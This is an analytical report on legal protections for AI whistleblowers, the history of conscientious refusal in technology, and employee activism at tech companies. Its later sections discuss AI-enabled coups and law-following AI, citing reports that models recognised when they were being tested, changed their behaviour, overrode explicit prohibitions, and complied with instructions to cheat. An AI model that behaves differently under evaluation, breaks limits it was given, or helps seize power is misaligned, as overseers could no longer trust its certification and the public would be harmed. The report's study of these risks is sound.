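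Haugen's approach works best against a company that reassures its investors. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in its filing before selling shares to the public, warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After that warning, an employee would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger in general, and would need to show that it had concealed something specific, such as a failed test.

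### The OpenAI exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Contracts can keep employees quiet even about things that no law requires them to keep secret. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned.

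Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million in equity at stake. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but when he refused he could not have known that he would.

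The agreements may have kept employees quiet without OpenAI ever enforcing them, because an employee who expected to lose their shares had the same reason to say nothing whether or not the company would really have taken them. Nobody knows how many people signed and then stayed silent, so it is impossible to tell how many warnings the agreements prevented.

Kokotajlo and 12 others published the Right to Warn letter the following month. Six of them did so anonymously. As Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported, they complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

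- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- allow current and former employees to criticise openly
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and needed to keep its technology from hostile countries and other malicious actors. The second point is a serious objection to the last request, because a document that proves a model can help build a weapon might also help someone build one. The signatories partly accepted this. They agreed that employees should first use a confidential process if an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The two sides still disagree about who decides whether the process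 is adequate, and a company has an obvious interest in saying that its own is.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports a concern through it monthly updates on what they have done about it.

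The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a member of a safety team but not an engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk while fixing a bug. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

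The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must fit one of the law's categories, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so this clause would not protect an employee who thought the Pentagon was using a model for lawful but dangerous surveillance.

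Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. The law requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and forbids materially false statements about those risks. If a company says it runs a certain test before each release and then skips the test, the false statement is illegal, so employees have a violation to report even if the release itself is legal. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, including those outside the safety team.

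New York's general whistleblower law is broader. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. It also protects those who refuse to take part in the activity. In most cases an employee must try to notify the employer before going to a public body.

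In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential website. Mondaq listed the laws she could use, including a state law on data security, the federal law against hacking and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. The invitation did not give insiders new rights or James new powers, so she could learn of a danger that none of these laws let her stop.

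Congress could remove some of the state protections. Lau and colleagues reported that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 that would have displaced several state AI laws, including SB 53. After AI safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said it would change the wording on state laws. If a federal law displaced all of SB 53 without replacing its employee protections, Californian safety staff would have less protection than they do now.

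### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, former employees and job applicants. A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to punish someone for a report that meets the directive's conditions. If an employer takes action that harms a whistleblower after a report, it must prove that it had another reason. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has expressly covered violations of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

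The directive also protects some people who go to the press, which is unusual. They must usually have reported to an authority first and received no adequate response, typically within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger.

Like most American laws, the directive mainly concerns breaches of law. But it also counts as breaches acts that defeat the purpose of certain EU rules without violating their wording. The AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company that knew about a serious danger and ignored it might therefore be breaking the law, so European employees face a smaller gap in protection than most Americans do.

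The gap is largest for harmful uses by governments, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The directive also leaves national security to the member states. An engineer in Paris who objected to a military system would have to rely on French law.

### The federal bill

The most important American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. The U.S. Senate bill lets them report two kinds of problem:

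- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law in connection with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

The last part would close much of the gap. Luskin explained in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that people would have to act in good faith but would not need to prove that anyone had broken a law. The bill requires a reasonable belief, which is a little stricter than good faith because a sincere person can still be careless.

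The wording may not clearly protect an engineer who finds a new danger and reports it the same day, which is a common situation. The violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger, not the danger itself, and the company has not yet had a chance to respond. A court might protect the engineer anyway, because the law would be meant to encourage such reports. But companies could argue that the report isn't covered, and the drafters could prevent this by adding a few words.

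People could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Journalists are not on the list. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration.

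The federal AI whistleblower bill allows only 90 days for the first complaint, because it uses the rules of an aviation law for that stage. The six-year limit described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the court case. The bill also provides for double the lost pay but doesn't mention shares. A court could include shares in its award of damages, though someone in Kokotajlo's position couldn't be sure that it would.

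Whistleblowers would get no rewards, although rewards seem to have made the biggest difference in health care. The case for rewards is weaker for AI, because paying people to report vague dangers could attract weak claims, and without a fine, taxpayers would have to fund the payments.

The bill has broad support. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that 22 groups had written to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, to support it. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, but failed. Legal 500 did not say who objected, and described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass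 the protections before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

No prominent AI company seems to have campaigned openly against the bill, and it would cost taxpayers little, so the delay is hard to blame on public opposition. The bill may be delayed simply because nobody influential is demanding it.

### The Veterans Affairs case

Federal employees have stronger legal rights than most AI engineers, but a dispute at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how slowly legal protection can work even for them. The VA hired a technology specialist in October 2020 to help speed up decisions on veterans' disability benefits. It was using an AI tool that sorted claims and was supposed to save three to five days on each decision.

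The employee tested the tool and told his supervisor in March 2021 that its claimed benefits were false. According to Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, the employee analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. He described the problems in a blog post, which the VA approved. The agency then put a new version of the tool into use without changing the underlying model, and he complained to the chief technology officer in May.

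By July the VA had withdrawn the tool, on the grounds that it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the employee's contract. The employee left on 7 July with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

The board that hears federal employees' cases dismissed his appeal without deciding whether the VA had punished him for speaking up. On 22 September 2026 an appeals court reversed the dismissal, ruling that the board should have heard the case because his allegation of gross mismanagement was detailed and plausible. By then he had spent more than five years establishing his right to a hearing, and he could still lose at the hearing itself.

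He was quite effective as a safeguard, though. The VA stopped using a harmful tool about four months after he first complained. His complaint probably contributed, since the agency gave much the same reason that he had. The public benefited quickly, but he suffered the consequences for years, so his colleagues might conclude that speaking up works but is better left to someone else.

Retaliation is also very hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues observed that almost nobody can prove what the reason was, and that employees who remain may draw their own conclusions. If OpenAI's explanation is true, this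 is unfair to the company, but the effect on employees could be the same.

### One engineer under each law

Suppose an engineer called Ana works on a product team at a frontier AI company in San Francisco. The company is about to sell an AI agent that adjusts the chemicals at water treatment plants. In tests, the agent sometimes kept adding chemicals after an operator told it to stop. Ana's managers know this but decide to go ahead because the operator can always cut the power. Ana thinks an accident could make 30 people seriously ill. Assume no American law forbids the sale.

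SB 53 would not protect her for reporting the danger, because she does not work on safety incidents and 30 people are too few. It probably would protect her if she moved to the safety team and an accident could injure 500 people. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if the company had also done something illegal, such as telling customers that the agent always stops on command.

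If Ana did the same job in New York, the state's general law would probably protect her once she had raised the problem with her managers. The federal bill would probably protect her too, because her managers have decided how to respond to the danger and she thinks their response is inadequate.

In the company's Berlin office, the answer might depend on the date. The AI Act counts AI used as a safety component in a public water supply as high-risk, but legislators have delayed the duties for such systems until December 2027, which leaves employees with less to report. Before that date, Ana would have to argue that the company was breaking some other rule or defeating the purpose of one.

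Now suppose that the product is a chatbot that covertly nudges millions of users toward the company's political opinions. This might do great harm to a democracy, but it would be difficult to describe as a danger to anyone's health or safety:

| Law | The water plant agent | The opinion-shaping chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No protection | No protection |
| California's general law | Only if the company breaks another law | Only if the company breaks another law |
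| New York's general law | Probably, if she works there | Probably only if the company breaks another law |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Probably | Perhaps, if it threatens national security or breaks federal law |
| EU directive | Uncertain before December 2027, then probably | Perhaps, because the AI Act bans some harmful manipulation |

In both cases Ana could still tell a journalist, but none of the American laws in the table would protect her if she did. She would be relying on the journalist to keep her name secret and hoping the company did not work out who had known.

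Protecting Ana from retaliation would not stop the sale either. She could report the water plant agent to New York's attorney general and keep her job, and the company could still launch it on schedule, because the attorney general has no power to forbid a lawful product. Cheung's letter led to a laboratory's closure because the agency that received it could revoke the laboratory's licence, but no American agency licenses AI models.

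## Individual conscience and refusal in the history of technology

Refusal here means declining a piece of work on grounds of conscience, whether or not the person stays in the job. Unlike a whistleblower, who has to find someone with the power to act, an engineer who refuses harmful work acts directly by withholding her own labor. This stops the work only if it can't be done without her or if enough other people refuse too.

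### What people do when told to cause harm

The best-known evidence comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), in which the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram invited 40 men to what they thought was a study of memory. The experimenter told each man to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising it by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Anyone who still refused after that could stop.

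Twenty-six of the 40 participants went to 450 volts, though many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would go to the end. The participants kept their $4.50 whatever they did, so they risked little more than an awkward conversation by refusing, while an engineer usually has much more to lose.

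People were much more likely to refuse when others refused first. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) added two actors who played fellow participants. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, leaving the real participant to carry on alone. Of 40 participants, 36 refused to finish, compared with 14 of 40 who had no such example. Of the 36, 27 said they would have stopped anyway, but many of them must have been wrong, since so few people stopped without the example.

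In another of Milgram's variations, the participant did a secondary task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Most people who help build a harmful system are in a similar position, because they contribute one part of something that somebody else uses.

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in California and published the results in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. Most people who passed that point in Milgram's study had gone on to the end. Seventy per cent of Burger's participants were willing to pass it, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Burger let people watch someone else refuse first, 63% were still willing, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that refusal spreads. But this doesn't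 overturn Milgram's result, because Burger used one refuser instead of two, and that person quit at 90 volts, before the victim had complained much.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a similar shortened version of Milgram's experiment in Poland, where 36 of 40 people went to 150 volts. They also cite an analysis of Milgram's variations. About 11% of people went to the end when they could stop without a face-to-face clash with the experimenter, compared with 55% when they could not. If people refuse more readily when they can avoid such a clash, an engineer who can decline a task by email will refuse more often than one who has to tell a manager in person.

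Obedience is not always so high. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), only 30% of people obeyed to the end when ordered to make increasingly hostile comments to someone taking a test. But most of the Amsterdam students in the later whistleblowing experiment did as they were told. Personality tests did not distinguish the students who complied from those who refused or reported the study, so choosing employees for their character probably would not ensure that a company had people willing to refuse.

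### Disputes over Milgram's results

Some of Milgram's participants may have obeyed because they realized the shocks were fake. Gina Perry, a historian of psychology, and three colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. Their paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reports that in 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than the others. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that 56% of the 656 people whose questionnaires the researchers studied had refused at some point, and that those who believed they were causing pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse.

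Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalyzed Milgram's data and concluded that obedient and disobedient participants had believed in the shocks to a very similar degree. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they also counted 20 replications from around the world, some closer to the original than others. The questionnaires can't settle whether participants believed the shocks were real, because people filled them in afterwards, when anyone who had obeyed had a good reason to remember having doubts. It is also hard to see why people who thought the shocks were fake would have trembled. Doubt about the shocks probably explains some of the obedience, but not most of it.

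Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, accept that people gave the shocks in Milgram's experiments but dispute his explanation. The famous 65% obedience rate comes from one of about 30 versions of the experiment. The share who obeyed fully ranged from none to nearly everyone, and overall most people refused. Participants tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, and typically refused when he said that they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher conclude that people continued because they believed in the scientific project they were helping with, not because they followed orders blindly. They call this engaged followership. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, even disobeyed his superior Heinrich Himmler when he thought Himmler insufficiently committed to the killing.

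Grzyb and Dolinski find this explanation weak. The experimenter had promised that people could leave at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke the promise, and they may have rebelled against that. They also cite a study in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. Supporters of engaged followership have had mixed results too. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues found in two online studies that people followed harmful instructions for longer when the research seemed more scientific, but not in a third.

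AI companies often describe their work as a mission to benefit humanity. If Haslam and Reicher are right, employees who believe in that mission will be the easiest to persuade that a harmful project serves it. Employees who privately think a project is wrong will work on it anyway if fear of confrontation matters more, though both explanations could apply in the same company.

Very few people refused in one of the worst real cases, even though their commander made refusal easy. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who led a German police battalion in occupied Poland, told his men to kill about 1,500 Jews from the town of Józefów, but offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. Perhaps 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or asked to stop after the killing began, and the others finished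 it that day.

### The atomic bomb

Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience before it built an atomic bomb. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officials suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons.

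Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the work. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb about seven months later. His exit couldn't encourage others to leave, because they didn't know why he had gone. He wrote in 1985 that some colleagues had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most of his colleagues, he thought, were content to leave the decision to somebody else. Most of the project's workers never faced a choice, because the army had not told them what they were making.

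Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected more openly. In June 1945 seven of them, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site before using it on a city. Within a week, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it. An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

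The Franck Report and the Szilard petition were objections by people who had already done what the project needed from them. If the Chicago physicists had refused to work in 1942, when they were building the first nuclear reactor, they might have delayed the bomb by months. By July 1945 they had little left to withhold. An AI researcher who trains a model and waits to see how the buyer uses it before objecting is in the same position, because by then the buyer may no longer need her.

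### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued hardest. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers broke off to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers again.

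NASA wanted Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, to approve the 1986 Challenger launch in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss in Utah signed it and faxed it over. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers knew the danger, wanted to stop the Challenger launch, and spoke up in time. They failed because NASA needed a signature from Thiokol, but not from any particular person there. McDonald's refusal would have stopped the launch if the rules had required the signature of the engineer who knew most about the seals. The disaster then stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years.

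### Missile defence and gene splicing

In 1985 physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. They thought the shield could not work and would speed up the arms race. Thousands of scientists signed, including more than half the professors in the 20 leading American physics departments.

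The research continued because most of the money went to companies and government weapons laboratories, where few people had signed the pledge, and plenty of other university researchers were willing to take the rest. The United States had spent about $30 billion by 1993 without building the shield. Congress regularly approved less than Reagan requested, and the pledge may have contributed by showing legislators how many experts doubted the plan. If so, it affected the programme as a public objection rather than by withholding labour, since the programme could continue without the people who refused.

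Biologists had more success a decade earlier. Paul Berg and ten colleagues worried that joining DNA from different organisms could create dangerous bacteria, so in July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments of this kind. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

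The work stopped for about seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on public funding that officials could withdraw. No company was yet selling a product based on the technique. Leaders in the field had asked for the pause, giving up their own experiments, and they wanted a delay rather than a ban. The pause worked among scientists who published their results and cared what their peers thought of them, but at about the same time the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

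Frontier AI companies are few, like the biologists of 1974, but they have products to sell and get most of their money from investors and customers.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. He reported a false alarm to his superiors because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

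Petrov may have saved the world, as people often say, but he had no weapons to fire and nobody had ordered him to fire any. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate, and they might have shared his doubts. Petrov himself said that he had been the right person on duty that night, because his colleagues had purely military training and might have just passed the warning on. A safeguard that depends on who is on duty is not reliable, even if it worked that night.

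### Which refusals people remember

Asilomar and Petrov are famous because things turned out well, or at least because people think a refusal made the difference. Many engineers have probably declined a task, watched a colleague do it, and never told anyone outside the office. Successes also go unrecorded when a manager drops an idea because the staff would never agree to it.

People can also invent refusals afterwards. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed to build a bomb because the physicists had not wanted to, on principle. Otto Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Versions of Weizsäcker's story circulated for decades, though most historians now think the German effort failed mainly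 because of scientific mistakes and a lack of resources.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) argues that journals, textbooks and the media prefer psychological findings that make ordinary people look bad. Milgram edited his teaching film to feature the most dramatic obedience, and Lönnqvist found about four times as many pages on topics such as conformity and prejudice as on helping and cooperation in three popular textbooks. The laboratory evidence that reaches the public therefore probably makes refusal look rarer than it is, while the famous historical cases make it look more effective than it is.

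### How many people have to refuse

Since neither kind of evidence gives a reliable success rate, it helps to ask what the rate would depend on. Suppose a project needs all of its *n* specialists, and each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. It goes ahead only if nobody refuses, so the chance that it stops is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even rare refusals can be a strong safeguard when a project needs every one of its specialists. If each of 20 specialists independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the probability that the project stops is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

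Usually, though, the project needs only *k* willing people out of *N* who could do the work. It then stops only if more than *N* − *k* of them refuse. The chance of that is the sum of

C(*N*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*)

for every *j* from *N* − *k* + 1 to *N*, where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *N*. For a project that needs 20 people, the chance that it stops is:

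| Chance that each person refuses | 20 people available | 25 available | 100 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 99% | 38% | almost 0 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 99.8% | almost 0 |
| 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 46% |

Having five spare people cuts the chance of stopping the project from 64% to about one in a thousand. With 100 people available, the project would almost always go ahead even if half of them were ready to refuse. These figures illustrate the replacement argument and explain why McDonald's signature and the physicists' pledge did not matter more.

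The model leaves out time. If the 20 people have spent years learning a system and replacing any of them would take six months, each of them is essential for that period, and a refusal delays the project even if it can't end it. The model also treats *p* as fixed, but a manager who expects objections will offer the job to people who seem willing, which lowers *p*.

Refusals are also not independent. If 20 essential specialists always made the same choice, and refused 5% of the time, the project would stop 5% of the time, instead of the 64% expected if they chose independently. The effect is reversed when a project has plenty of possible replacements, because it then stops only if many people refuse together. In Milgram's experiments, about 35% of participants refused when alone, and 90% refused after seeing two others refuse. If a project needed 20 people out of 100, it would almost never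 stop at the first rate, and would stop 99.8% of the time at the second. Burger's weaker result is a reason to expect a smaller effect at work, but employees who want to stop a project with many possible staff still do better to refuse together.

### When machines do the work

Soldiers have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing to take part. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. The coup leaders had few other capable units they could trust. In Beijing in May 1989, by contrast, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Tiananmen Square. His troops went in under other commanders, and a military court sent him to prison.

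Military training seems to make refusal less common without eliminating it. When experimenters told people to give someone a shock, 62% of officer cadets disobeyed at least a tenth of the time in one round, compared with 75% of civilians, according to *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*.

AI could make these refusals irrelevant. Even dictators rely on other people today, such as soldiers and civil servants, but *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems could replace many of those people if they outperform top human experts in planning, weapons development and hacking. The paper suggests that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects would be the most likely to attempt a coup this way, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Amodei makes a version of the same argument when he worries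 about autocracies that no longer need many people to carry out their orders.

Some military work already needs far fewer people. Project Maven is a Pentagon system that uses AI to combine satellite images, radar and other data and to suggest targets. It has let 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, which cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An air strike also needs pilots, mechanics and commanders, but the change shows how quickly one group whose consent mattered can shrink.

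Suppose an army has 10,000 people with the right training, and a leader wants them to help track and attack political opponents. If the job takes 2,000 people, it fails when more than 80% of the 10,000 refuse, but if it takes only 20, more than 99.8% have to refuse. With the smaller team, fewer people would also know about the plan, so fewer could warn a journalist or a legislator.

One advantage of a small team is that each of the 20 members would know that her refusal mattered. In the experiments with mice, people behaved better when they thought their own choice would decide the outcome. This would restrain a leader most if he had to use 20 particular people, and would do little if he could pick the 20 most loyal out of 10,000.

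Automation may also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die in private. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When people could instead set a dial for a machine somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Similarly, a general may hesitate more to order a massacre explicitly than to set a system's priorities in a way that leads to one, though an experiment on cheating for a few cents is very weak evidence about decisions to kill.

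In a later part of the research, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model to carry out. About half of the people instructed to cheat refused completely, although they would have earned more by complying. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly complied. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would refuse. But it does show that replacing people with machines can remove refusals without anyone intending to.

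### Machines that refuse

If AI takes over employees' work, perhaps it could also take over their role in refusing harmful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. Human agents already have this duty, since an employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still guilty of it. The paper contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which would serve their owners even if that meant breaking the law. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

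O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that officials should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them government power. This would restore some of the obstacles to unlawful orders that automation removes. A president who wanted to arrest opponents unlawfully would then need to get past the software as well as any remaining staff.

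A reliable system of this kind could be a better safeguard than human conscience, because it would have no career to protect and would apply the same standard on every shift. In the terms of the model, though, thousands of copies of one AI system share a single *p*, because nearly all of them will refuse a given order or nearly all will comply. Instead of having to win over many separate people among 10,000 soldiers, a leader with 10,000 copies needs to find only one instruction that works, or one engineer willing to retrain the system.

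It is also hard to confirm that an AI system would refuse when it mattered. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal side of the proposal for law-following AI is workable but doubts the technical side. In earlier experiments, AI models had recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour, and some had overridden explicit prohibitions. A model could therefore obey the law during certification and break it later. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods can't reliably produce law-following systems. Hernandez Delgado objects that they don't explain why teaching AI to follow the law should be easier than teaching it good values.

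The law can also be a poor guide. Suppose a law required an officer to approve every air strike. An AI system could satisfy the wording by showing the officer a list of a thousand targets with one button to approve them all. To recognize the problem, the system has to understand the rule's purpose, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. Laws can lag behind technology, as they did with the location data that American agencies bought without warrants, and a government can change them. An AI system that followed only the law would not have kept Anthropic's two limits, because the Pentagon was asking for all lawful uses. Such a system might also work against people with good reasons to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

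O'Keefe and colleagues could answer that it would be worse for developers to write their own moral views into the systems, because a few companies would then decide what governments may do. The Pentagon's supporters made this objection in Anthropic's case. A system that refused only clearly illegal orders would still block many coups and massacres, since most are illegal when they start.

The hardest design problem is deciding who may overrule the machine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog that refuses its blind owner's command to go because it is not safe. It also assumes that a chain of command should let the user override an objection. That is sensible when a guide dog has misjudged the traffic, but if a general can override a weapon's objection to an unlawful order, the objection achieves only a delay and perhaps a record. If nobody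 can override it, a mistaken objection could leave soldiers undefended, which is what worried the appeals judges about Claude. Requiring an independent person, such as a judge, to agree to any override would avoid the worst of both problems, but might be too slow in combat.

An AI system that can refuse orders restrains a government only if the government accepts such a system. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems partly because the company would not drop its limits on use, and other suppliers were available. A government that wants obedient AI can buy it elsewhere or train its own, unless a law requires that the AI be able to refuse. Human conscience would then matter mostly among the few engineers who train and test the models, because they could still refuse to build one that obeys every order.

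## Petitions, walkouts and resignations at technology companies

Managers can easily fire and replace two protesters, but they would struggle to replace 2,000, as Abdalla (2025) points out in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*. Employees of technology companies have tried to use this leverage through petitions, walkouts and threats to resign. Companies sometimes changed their practices in response, but sometimes changed only their statements.

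### What gives employees power, and what weakens it

Employees have bargaining power if failing to reach an agreement would hurt the company and they can withstand the consequences themselves. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) used this idea to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with their employers. So few people had the right skills that a specialist with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a company couldn't keep operating with a skeleton staff. Companies that sell to the public are also more vulnerable to bad publicity than one like Palantir, which relies on large clients. Belfield quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

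Competition between AI companies adds to employees' power, because it makes executives reluctant to lose researchers as well as reluctant to slow down. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and needs three months to replace a team that resigns, it loses its whole lead. The loss is worse if the team joins the rival.

Being paid in company shares usually discourages employees from resigning or opposing a profitable product. Suppose an engineer is due $4 million in shares, in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million. If she stays and persuades the company to drop a profitable product, the shares she already has may lose value. Once she has sold some of her shares, though, she can afford to resign or to fund a political campaign her employer opposes.

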